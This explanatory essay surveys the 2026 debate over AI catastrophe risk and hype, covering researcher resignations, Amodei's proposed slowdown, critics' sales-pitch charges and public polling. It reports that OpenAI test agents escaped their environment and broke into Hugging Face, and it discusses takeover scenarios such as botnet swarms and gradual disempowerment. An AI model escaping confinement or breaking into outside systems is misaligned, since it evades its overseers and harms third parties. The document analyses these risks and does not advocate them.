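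In his most widely shared sentence, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting what his colleagues believed could happen, which is weaker than a prediction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. That period ends in 2036, several years after Coxon's, but the figure is still more than twice the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 for the next hundred years.

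Coxon's complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they work under, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call it fake. Researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

In the same thread, Coxon told readers not to underestimate AI. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying there would soon be superhuman systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". Optimists also promise the second of these abilities, so a reader who believed only that part of his resignation letter would have expected a boom.

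Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote on 11 September that humanity "may not survive this transition". The next day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised to adopt one of Amodei's proposals, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right."

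The call had precedents. In June, Anthropic had raised the idea of slowing or suspending development. In late July, Altman had said that developers might need to slow down, and at about the same time more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable safety resignation or mass statement from the leading companies since 2023. This time, though, a senior researcher still employed at the company publicly backed the warning.

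### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his fear that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

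His other reason was an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. During testing, a group of its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. They did little damage, but Amodei argued that a more capable and similarly misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. His argument applies the formula from the beginning to a real event, since the expected harm grows when a system becomes more powerful and its dangerous tendency stays the same.

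He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's damage premise. Carlsmith had hoped that smaller accidents would frighten people into acting before a larger one, and the Hugging Face break-in seems to have had some of that effect. How much it shows about the danger is debatable. ABC News notes that researchers have cautioned against calling the system "rogue", because it was pursuing a goal that people had set.

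Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each leading company with roughly an employee's access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

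He had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On his account, powerful AI is the source of both the benefit and the danger, and people need fairly powerful AI to learn how to make it safe.

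### The same definition in two essays

Amodei had already written a long essay about each belief. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what "powerful AI" could do for humanity. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarised this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

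The essay's argument about medicine depends heavily on that definition. Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, usually a technique such as gene editing or genome sequencing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could also have come sooner. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit any gene. He therefore thinks that many more talented researchers, which powerful AI would supply, could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

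He accepts that experiments take time, data are often missing, and laws and habits slow everything down. He says an aligned AI wouldn't want to break the law, and that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks". The hopeful essay is therefore about the futures in which powerful AI arrives and doesn't cause a catastrophe, which the benefit formula represents as *a* − *c*.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that the best way to start discussing AI's risks was the way he had started with its benefits, by stating precisely what level of AI he meant. He then repeated his 2024 definition. He also described two ways he could be wrong. AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagines, or it might advance quickly and some or all of the risks might never materialise. Slow progress would undermine both essays, while fast progress without the dangers would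 undermine only the one about risks.

In 2024 he had written that most people underestimate both how radical AI's benefits could be and how bad its risks could be. Someone who thinks people underestimate AI's power would naturally believe both. The September essay discusses the benefits and risks together again. It opens with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

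By November Amodei was describing AI as capable of great good and great ill, much like the human mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build the systems and how well societies govern them. That explains how he can fear AI and sell it without contradicting himself. It doesn't show that his company's presence in the race lowers the risk, which is much harder to check.

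### The charge

Quartz described the January essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". The suspicion behind that remark predates the essay. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's inflated promises at face value and turns them into threats. For example, a critic who warns that social media can control people's minds is repeating roughly what the platforms tell advertisers. Vinsel was mostly complaining about critics outside the industry, such as scholars and journalists.

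In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, because a technology that can destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". He added that fear also brings cheap publicity, lets a company present itself as the safe alternative to its rivals, and can persuade governments to put heavy rules on competitors.

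The charge was familiar well before Coxon resigned. *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026) made it in May against companies such as Anthropic that warn of disaster and then take in tens of billions of dollars. In June Anthropic published a report on AI that builds its own successors, which combined hope for "enormous good" with the worry that people could lose control. A blog post, *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*, quotes a critic who calls such reports "doom trolling". The critic's evidence is that the report seemed to propose a worldwide pause but said only that a slowdown would be good if possible. Anthropic would keep going as long as the least cautious companies did.

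After Coxon's posts, Richard Seymour renewed the charge in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, published in Jacobin on 16 September 2026. He argued that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He also thought the fantasy of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of this in their experiments with headlines.

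Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, explains the commercial logic in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that AI costs so much that investors will get their money back only if people use it throughout their lives, which people will do only if they think it very good. He jokes that if AI can end civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He notes that industry leaders signed an open letter in March 2023 warning of profound risks, and that investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

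In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that interviewers defer to it. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could respond only with shock. Ball adds that the industry has told this story so successfully that its own people now seem to believe it.

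### Power, motive and truth

Serazio, Seymour and Ball make different accusations, but some of their readers will hear them as one, so it helps to consider three claims separately.

| Claim | Does it follow from the warning? | What evidence would bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker thinks AI will become very powerful | Yes, if the feared catastrophe needs powerful AI | The wording of the warning |
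| The speaker is warning people in order to sell AI | No | What the speaker gives up, says in private and does elsewhere |
| The danger isn't real | No | Evidence about AI systems and how people control them |

The claim about power follows from the formula at the beginning. Hubinger can't put the chance of extinction above 10% without putting the chance of AI that could cause it at least as high. Serazio's joke about emails also holds for the kind of system Coxon described, which could revolutionise any field, but it wouldn't hold for a narrow tool that could only design pathogens.

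Even so, the warning is a poor advertisement for any one company. Coxon's claims covered the whole industry, so they would promote OpenAI's products as much as Anthropic's. As Ng noticed, a company that wants to profit from the fear has to add that its own systems are safer. Coxon and Hubinger did the opposite. Hubinger thought Anthropic was doing its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

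The critics concede more about motive than their headlines suggest. Serazio says the risks can be real and the warnings can still be part of the sale, "intentional or not". Ball describes insiders who have come to believe their own story, which makes them mistaken but honest. Ng wrote that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about the merits of policies. Seymour comes closest to accusing insiders over their intentions, since he says what they really mean.

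A speaker's motive can make a warning worthless as evidence without making it false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as Coxon fears. If a company head would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, hearing it should leave the listener at 10%. If a researcher is three times as likely to resign and warn when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds triple from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability rises to 25%. A warning should lower the listener's estimate only if the speaker is more likely to give it when AI is harmless, and commercial interest alone doesn't have that effect.

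Three is a made-up number, and it may be too high. The leading companies employ thousands of people, so somebody would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were modest. Researchers at one company who agree with each other are also not independent witnesses, because they have read the same papers and talked to each other. Ball's objection about expertise also applies, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting whether humanity will survive it. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' forecasts of near-term events were no more accurate overall than the superforecasters'.

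Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), by Leigh Phillips, explains that many on the left use "criti-hype" to mean alarm that exaggerates AI's power and so helps big technology companies. Anyone who makes this charge rejects the capability premise, and should expect neither the catastrophe nor the boom. That position was easier to hold in 2021. Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and AI proved several in 2026. Phillips, writing in the same magazine a day after Seymour, thought the left should stop dismissing the dangers as hype and confront them through unions and state regulation.

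### What the warnings cost the people who gave them

Coxon anticipated the accusation and wrote in his post that it was "not a marketing stunt". The shares he gave up are better evidence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he could gain nothing by raising the company's value. He still owned OpenAI shares, which might have gained value if his posts had made people more excited about AI in general, though he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

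Warnings can bring attention as well as money. The post had more than 115 million views by the following day, and Ng argued that praise and attention can lead people from mild statements about AI to increasingly alarming ones, after which they feel bound to stay consistent. This might explain a long career of warnings, but it is a poor explanation for a warning from a little-known researcher who had spent three years building the models.

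According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak cautiously in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If they were using the danger as publicity, they would sound more alarmed in public than in private. This is one person's account, but other employees could contradict it, and Hubinger responded that Coxon was right.

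Other warnings came from people without a product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Benton said he had left Anthropic to hold AI companies accountable. Ball mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, seven years before Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic. The industry may have spread the story of extinction but didn't invent it, which weakens Ball's argument that the industry imposed the story on everyone else.

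Some AI businesses don't warn of catastrophe. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, calls the warnings of extinction nonsense. If fear were simply good for sales, Huang would have had reason to spread it. A critic could answer that Nvidia and Anthropic have different interests, since a slowdown might cut orders for chips while a reputation for caution helps Anthropic stand out.

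The companies' own sacrifices are harder to assess. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and offered them desks, badges and company laptops. Some had started work by November. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. But he explains in the same essay how good conduct benefits the company. Some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, other companies then copy the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. An action that attracts staff and customers is weaker evidence of sincerity than a pure sacrifice.

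Amodei's larger proposal could even favour his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without taking away their commercial advantage. If all developers slowed down together, the leader would stay ahead. This is a reason to let somebody other than the leader write the rules, which is Karpf's main point, but it doesn't weaken the reasons for slowing down.

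### Did the warnings sell anything?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how customers or investors reacted in September. Anthropic and OpenAI were still preparing to list their shares, so there was no daily price to check. Critics point out that money kept coming in after the companies issued their warnings. Karpf mentions that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. But AI also became much better between 2023 and 2026, which is enough by itself to explain why investors paid more for it. The $30 trillion figure is also a conventional sales pitch. It depends on AI being able to do a large share of the world's paid work, not on any risk of extinction.

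In theory, an investor who believes in a 10% risk of extinction has no reason to move money from AI companies to a bakery chain, because extinction would make those shares worthless too. If the warning also convinces them that AI will be enormously powerful, they should prefer the AI shares. This is the strongest argument for Serazio's view, because it applies even to investors who fully believe the warning. But restrictions such as new laws or a compulsory slowdown would hurt AI companies in particular.

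Warnings make regulation more likely. The Straits Times reported calls from US lawmakers for new AI rules after the Anthropic researchers spoke out, and Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, doesn't believe AI will exterminate anyone, but expects the idea to harm the industry that spreads it by helping the movement against big technology companies.

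The closest evidence on ordinary customers is the experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which alarming texts made readers gloomier about AI but no more impressed by it. This doesn't support the idea that fear makes the public want the product, though one experiment of this size can't rule out a small gain in another market, such as business software.

The industry's advertisers also seem to doubt that fear of catastrophe sells subscriptions. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with the product organising a book club or drafting a child's fan letter. Companies could have used the fear of catastrophe in their commercials if they thought it would sell. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Amodei denied being responsible for the public's sense of doom about AI, though he acknowledged that the industry had a problem with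 trust.

Readers can also accept everything the companies say about AI's power and still refuse to buy their products. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* draws that conclusion in its title.

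## People who hold one belief without the other

Jensen Huang can bet on AI and dismiss the danger without contradicting the formula given at the beginning. The reverse position is harder to reconcile with the formula, because someone who doubts that powerful AI will arrive can expect a catastrophe only from weaker AI.

| Very powerful AI? | Catastrophe? | What people with this view reject | Who tends to hold it |
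|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither premise | Yudkowsky, Soares, Hubinger |
| Yes | No | The danger premise | Accelerationists, and researchers who think control will be easy |
| No | Yes | The idea that a catastrophe needs very powerful AI | Critics who fear unreliable systems or accumulating harms |
| No | No | The capability premise | Critics who think both the fear and the hope are hype |

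Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, holds both beliefs. According to Prospect, he thinks AI could make people almost unbelievably prosperous and healthy, and that its goals are unknowable and dangerous. People who reject both beliefs are probably more common than the public debate suggests, since someone who thinks AI is no big deal has little reason to argue about it.

### Power without catastrophe

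Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen predicts that every child will have an endlessly patient AI tutor, every scientist will have an AI assistant, and economic growth will speed up. He dismisses the risk of human extinction, arguing that evolution gave living things a drive to survive, while AI is code that people write, own and control, with no more reason to turn on anyone than a toaster has.

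But AI could be dangerous without having evolved. Carlsmith's argument requires neither life nor a survival instinct, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal that people had set. So Andreessen's case depends on his claim that people control AI, and researchers who worry about catastrophe dispute that claim.

His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from the same year, adds that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and calls those deaths a form of murder. Even people who take extinction seriously can see merit in this argument, since longer lives also justified the largest gambles in Jones's model at high curvature. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk.

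Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), accepts something close to Carlsmith's disempowerment premise and denies only the last premise, that losing control would be a catastrophe. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he argued that AI will eventually take over from people as the leading force in the world, and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

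Other researchers argue that people will keep control of AI. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who work on machine learning, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They point out that companies pay for AI partly because it is easier to control than employees are. Developers can read and change every number inside a model, which parents and employers can't do with a brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly towards the behaviour developers want. Evolution had only crude rewards to work with, and still led most people to care about their families. Researchers can also run the same model thousands of times in invented situations to see what it would do if tempted.

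Belrose and Pope also think that models will learn human values early, because ordinary human writing is full of moral judgements. They expect a system to care about the right things before it is clever enough to be dangerous.

Their argument is much stronger than Andreessen's because it explains why control should work. Its weak point is the assumption that developers who can read the numbers can also understand them. Carlsmith worried that developers don't know which objectives their training has produced, and access to every number doesn't give them that knowledge. The Hugging Face break-in is also evidence against the idea that present methods make control easy, but the damage was small, so it's compatible with a 1% risk of catastrophe.

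Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, is more confident still. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, effectively zero, with the 99% of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. LeCun thinks machines will eventually surpass people, but that their designers can give them objectives that keep them obedient. Experts surveyed for the paper who saw AI as a controllable tool held a similar view. The sceptics in the 2023 study of paired forecasters had another reason for calm. They expected AI to outthink people long before it controlled events.

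### Grave harm without a sudden takeover

In the usual catastrophe story, AI quickly becomes superhuman and then seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophe without a seizure of power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't run without them. Companies needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, these institutions stop needing people and have less reason to serve them.

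If a government collected most of its revenue from AI companies and hardly any from wages, it would have less reason to keep its citizens content, as is already true of some governments funded by oil. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but their votes and purchases would matter less each year. These changes would also reinforce each other, because whoever gained economic power could use it to increase their political influence. People could end up with no real say over their future even if no AI lied, rebelled or planned to take over.

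The gradual disempowerment story drops the claim in Carlsmith's argument that optimists find easiest to reject, that AI systems will seek power for themselves. It keeps almost all of the capability premise, because people will still be needed until AI can do nearly everything they do at lower cost. An economy with AI that capable would probably be booming. So someone who fears gradual disempowerment expects a slower catastrophe than the usual story describes, but expects as much from AI as Andreessen does.

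Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes a path to catastrophe that requires less capable AI. It contrasts a single decisive disaster with an accumulation of smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. Each harm weakens society a little, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Present-day AI already contributes to some of these harms. The final collapse is difficult to justify, because societies have come through wars and plagues without collapsing for good. The argument has to explain why these harms would be harder to recover from.

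The psychologist Gary Marcus uses the term "mediocre AI" for the danger from weak systems. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he argued that software can cause serious problems without being superintelligent if it is unreliable, widely used and connected to things that matter. On this view, the danger comes from how much authority people give a system, so someone could worry more about it because they think it is stupid.

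*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) makes a political case against pursuing autonomous systems that outperform humans. It argues that the pursuit is unproductive because it aims to replace people when it could help them work together, and dangerous because it concentrates wealth and decisions in an engineering elite. A reader can accept all of this and still expect the superhuman systems never to work, because the pursuit itself moves money and authority to that elite.

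Some critics of the AI industry who seem to hold only one of the two beliefs are close to the usual argument. Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight lawsuits over AI training, complains in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that journalists keep describing AI catastrophe as science fiction. He thinks a catastrophe from failed alignment is much more likely than one from an AI with "malignant agency", but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require malice either. Butterick also considers it plausible that AI systems could hack their way out of confinement, and notes that this is already happening.

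Critics who expect only weak AI can point to serious harm, but they have more trouble explaining how such AI could cause extinction. Their best example is a narrow tool for designing pathogens.

### Rejecting the power and the danger together

The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, existing or on the way, when it doesn't. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. Bender's article is about how people have since used the idea to allocate resources and organise their understanding of the world. If "AI" names no single thing, the claims that it will become extremely powerful and that it will kill everyone or make everyone rich have no clear meaning.

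In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat doomers and boosters as making two versions of the same mistake. The formulas for catastrophe and benefit both include AI's power as a factor, so denying that power lowers the estimates of both.

Sinha (2026) made a similar argument about language in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, after the warnings of September 2026. President Trump had just told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it wins. Sinha writes that only the utopian hype matches the panic over rogue synthetic minds, and that both rest on broken metaphors that misdirect public concern and derail policy.

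The disputes over the definition of AGI show that words matter here, but the argument from terminology is weaker than it looks, because the warnings can be restated without the disputed words. Coxon said that some computer systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real resources. Whether he was right depends on what the systems can do, not on what people call them, and by late 2026 they could do a great deal.

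Critics on the left often take this position, as Seymour did in the essay on doomsaying. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam, who called this a generational mistake. Achiam is hardly neutral, since he works for OpenAI, whose claims the left doubts. The polls show, however, that ordinary left-leaning voters haven't followed the intellectuals.

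### Transformative without superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compared AI with electricity, accept only part of the capability premise. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warn that readers who accepted their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. The thesis is mostly about how slowly people and organisations change, so it could still hold even if models became much better.

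In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) place their view on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects on the world, such as regulation, professional norms and institutional inertia.

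| | Bottlenecks taken less seriously | Bottlenecks taken seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Potential taken seriously** | Technological determinism: superintelligence will transform society by itself, sweeping the bottlenecks away | The "missing" quadrant: AI is transformative, and institutions shape how society gets through the change |
| **Potential taken less seriously** | Neither matters much | Existing organisations, professions and rules are fixed points, and technology must fit around them |

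Kapoor and colleagues put many AI company heads in the determinist quadrant and were surprised to find some of the industry's strongest critics there too. Those critics think superintelligence would be all-powerful, so they focus on slowing AI's progress. The chart has no axis for danger, so people who expect paradise can share a quadrant with those who expect extinction.

This classification of company heads is a little unfair to Amodei. Kapoor and colleagues link to his *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example, but that essay does allow for bottlenecks. He still expects a century's progress in a few years, so they disagree about how much the bottlenecks would matter.

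Kapoor and colleagues think AI could bring great benefits in medicine, but only if people reform their institutions. Determinists say superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases. Their opponents answer that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the opponents and also ask how to make the trials faster.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this automation would lead to an explosion of progress. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks where anyone can check the result and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. AI's mathematical proofs are consistent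 with this gap, because a proof is about the easiest kind of result to check. But the gap describes present systems, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as the models improve.

The bottleneck argument gives people more reason to lower their hopes for AI than to stop fearing it. A hospital that wants to use a new drug has to wait for trials and approval. Someone using AI to make a weapon doesn't have to wait, and neither would a swarm of agents spreading through hijacked computers. If bottlenecks slow the benefits more than the attacks, a person who takes them seriously might reasonably become less hopeful and no less afraid. Kapoor and colleagues seem aware of this, since they favour a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI is only one, and call society's resilience the most neglected.

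### What two separate polls can show

Most of the public has never read these arguments. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a survey a month earlier, reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), only 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the Anthropic staff who answered.

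It's tempting to conclude that Americans fear a technology they don't believe in. The two percentages do guarantee some overlap between fear and doubt, if we treat both polls as describing the same population. Since 73% were concerned and at most 39% expected the discovery, at least 34% must have been concerned without expecting it. The true figure could be much higher:

| Share of American adults | Lowest possible | If the two answers are unrelated | Highest possible |
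|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, and expect the discovery | 12% | 28% | 39% |
| Concerned, and don't expect it | 34% | 45% | 61% |
| Not concerned, and expect the discovery | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Not concerned, and don't expect it | 0% | 16% | 27% |

The polls are therefore compatible with a strong positive link between the beliefs, a strong negative one, or none. Fewer than a third of the people who expect the discovery are concerned if the first column of figures is correct, and all of them are if the last column gives the correct overlap.

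The minimum of 34% also doesn't prove that these people think AI will be weak. The discovery question had a deadline of 2030 and the survival question had none, so someone could expect powerful AI in 2045 and worry about it now. People can also be concerned about something they consider unlikely. The survival question didn't ask how AI would threaten anyone, either. When Quinnipiac asked about harm to humanity more generally, 52% were more concerned about people misusing AI and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Misuse may require less capable AI. Coxon's resignation also fell between the two polls and might have changed both answers.

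Sacher and colleagues asked the same people about AI's abilities and one kind of harm, unemployment. Those who expected AI to do more of their own work by 2030 also expected higher unemployment. This relationship was very similar among American workers and Anthropic staff, though the two groups disagreed about how capable AI would be. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, also reports a gap in economic growth. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median American adult's beliefs implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. The staff's belief in AI's power therefore went with both faster growth and higher unemployment, though unemployment is a much less severe harm than extinction.

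Other polls suggest that belief in AI's power only partly explains belief in catastrophe. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The latest figures are 61% and 44%. AI improved just as much for both groups, so its progress alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. The two groups might have noticed the progress to different degrees, but it seems more likely that people take their opinion of AI from their political side.

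People who don't fear AI catastrophe rarely give AI's weakness as their reason. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked Americans why they rejected a 2023 statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many said that other problems mattered more. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 9% said AI would stay under human control, and only 5% said it wasn't capable of causing harm. Some of the 23% may have been thinking of AI's limits without saying so.

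Many people are both hopeful and fearful about AI. Gallup (2026) found that 52% of Americans think AI does equal amounts of harm and good, but people who expect a lot of both and people who expect little of either could give that answer. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years, while 57% expected it to have one on medical research. At least 40% therefore expected AI to help medicine without expecting it to be good for the country.

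### A survey that asked the same people

One survey comes close to asking both questions of the same random sample. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports answers from 1,026 of the 4,046 Swedish adults invited to take part between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would bring each of six developments and, if so, when. Major medical breakthroughs were the most widely expected, at 83%. About 40% expected much better living standards, 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 28% expected computers or robots that could do every kind of job as well as people.

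Fors Connolly and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers:

| Share who expect each development | Optimists (47% of people) | Ambivalent (42%) | Sceptics (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Much better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Serious damage to democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
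| Superintelligence beyond human control | 11% | 65% | about 11% |

(The last figure for sceptics is an estimate from the overall share.)

The optimists seem to be ordinary members of the public who accept much of AI's power but doubt the danger, while the sceptics seem to reject both. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were much more likely to be optimists than sceptics, so the typical Swedish sceptic probably has little in common with Bender and sees AI as remote.

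Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence were no more likely than other respondents to expect AI to bring major benefits. About 34% of them expected much better living standards, compared with about 45% of everyone else. For medical breakthroughs the figures were nearly equal, at 81% and 84%. These percentages are a rough reconstruction, which is possible because the method assumes that answers within each group are unrelated. A shared belief in AI's power would make people more likely to give both answers, but someone who expects to lose control of superintelligent machines has an obvious reason to doubt that life will get better, though medical breakthroughs could arrive before control is lost.

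Some people also believed in the danger without believing in the power. More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job, so at least one Swede in twenty expected the first without the second. Some may have answered carelessly. Others may have thought that a machine could outwit everyone and still be unable to fix a roof, much as the sceptical forecasters separated physical from intellectual skill. Comparing each person's two answers would test this directly, but Fors Connolly and colleagues left the question about jobs out of their groupings because they considered such machines neither good nor bad in themselves.

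Among people who expected both machines that do every job and uncontrollable superintelligence, the dates they gave for the two had a correlation of 0.70, the highest in the survey. People who expected uncontrollable superintelligence sooner also expected better living standards sooner, with a correlation of 0.53, and earlier medical breakthroughs, at 0.42. We would see this pattern if each person had a single view of how fast AI was moving and used it to date both good and bad developments. But the dates for all fifteen pairs of developments were positively correlated, so part of the pattern may come from a habit of choosing early or late answers to every question.
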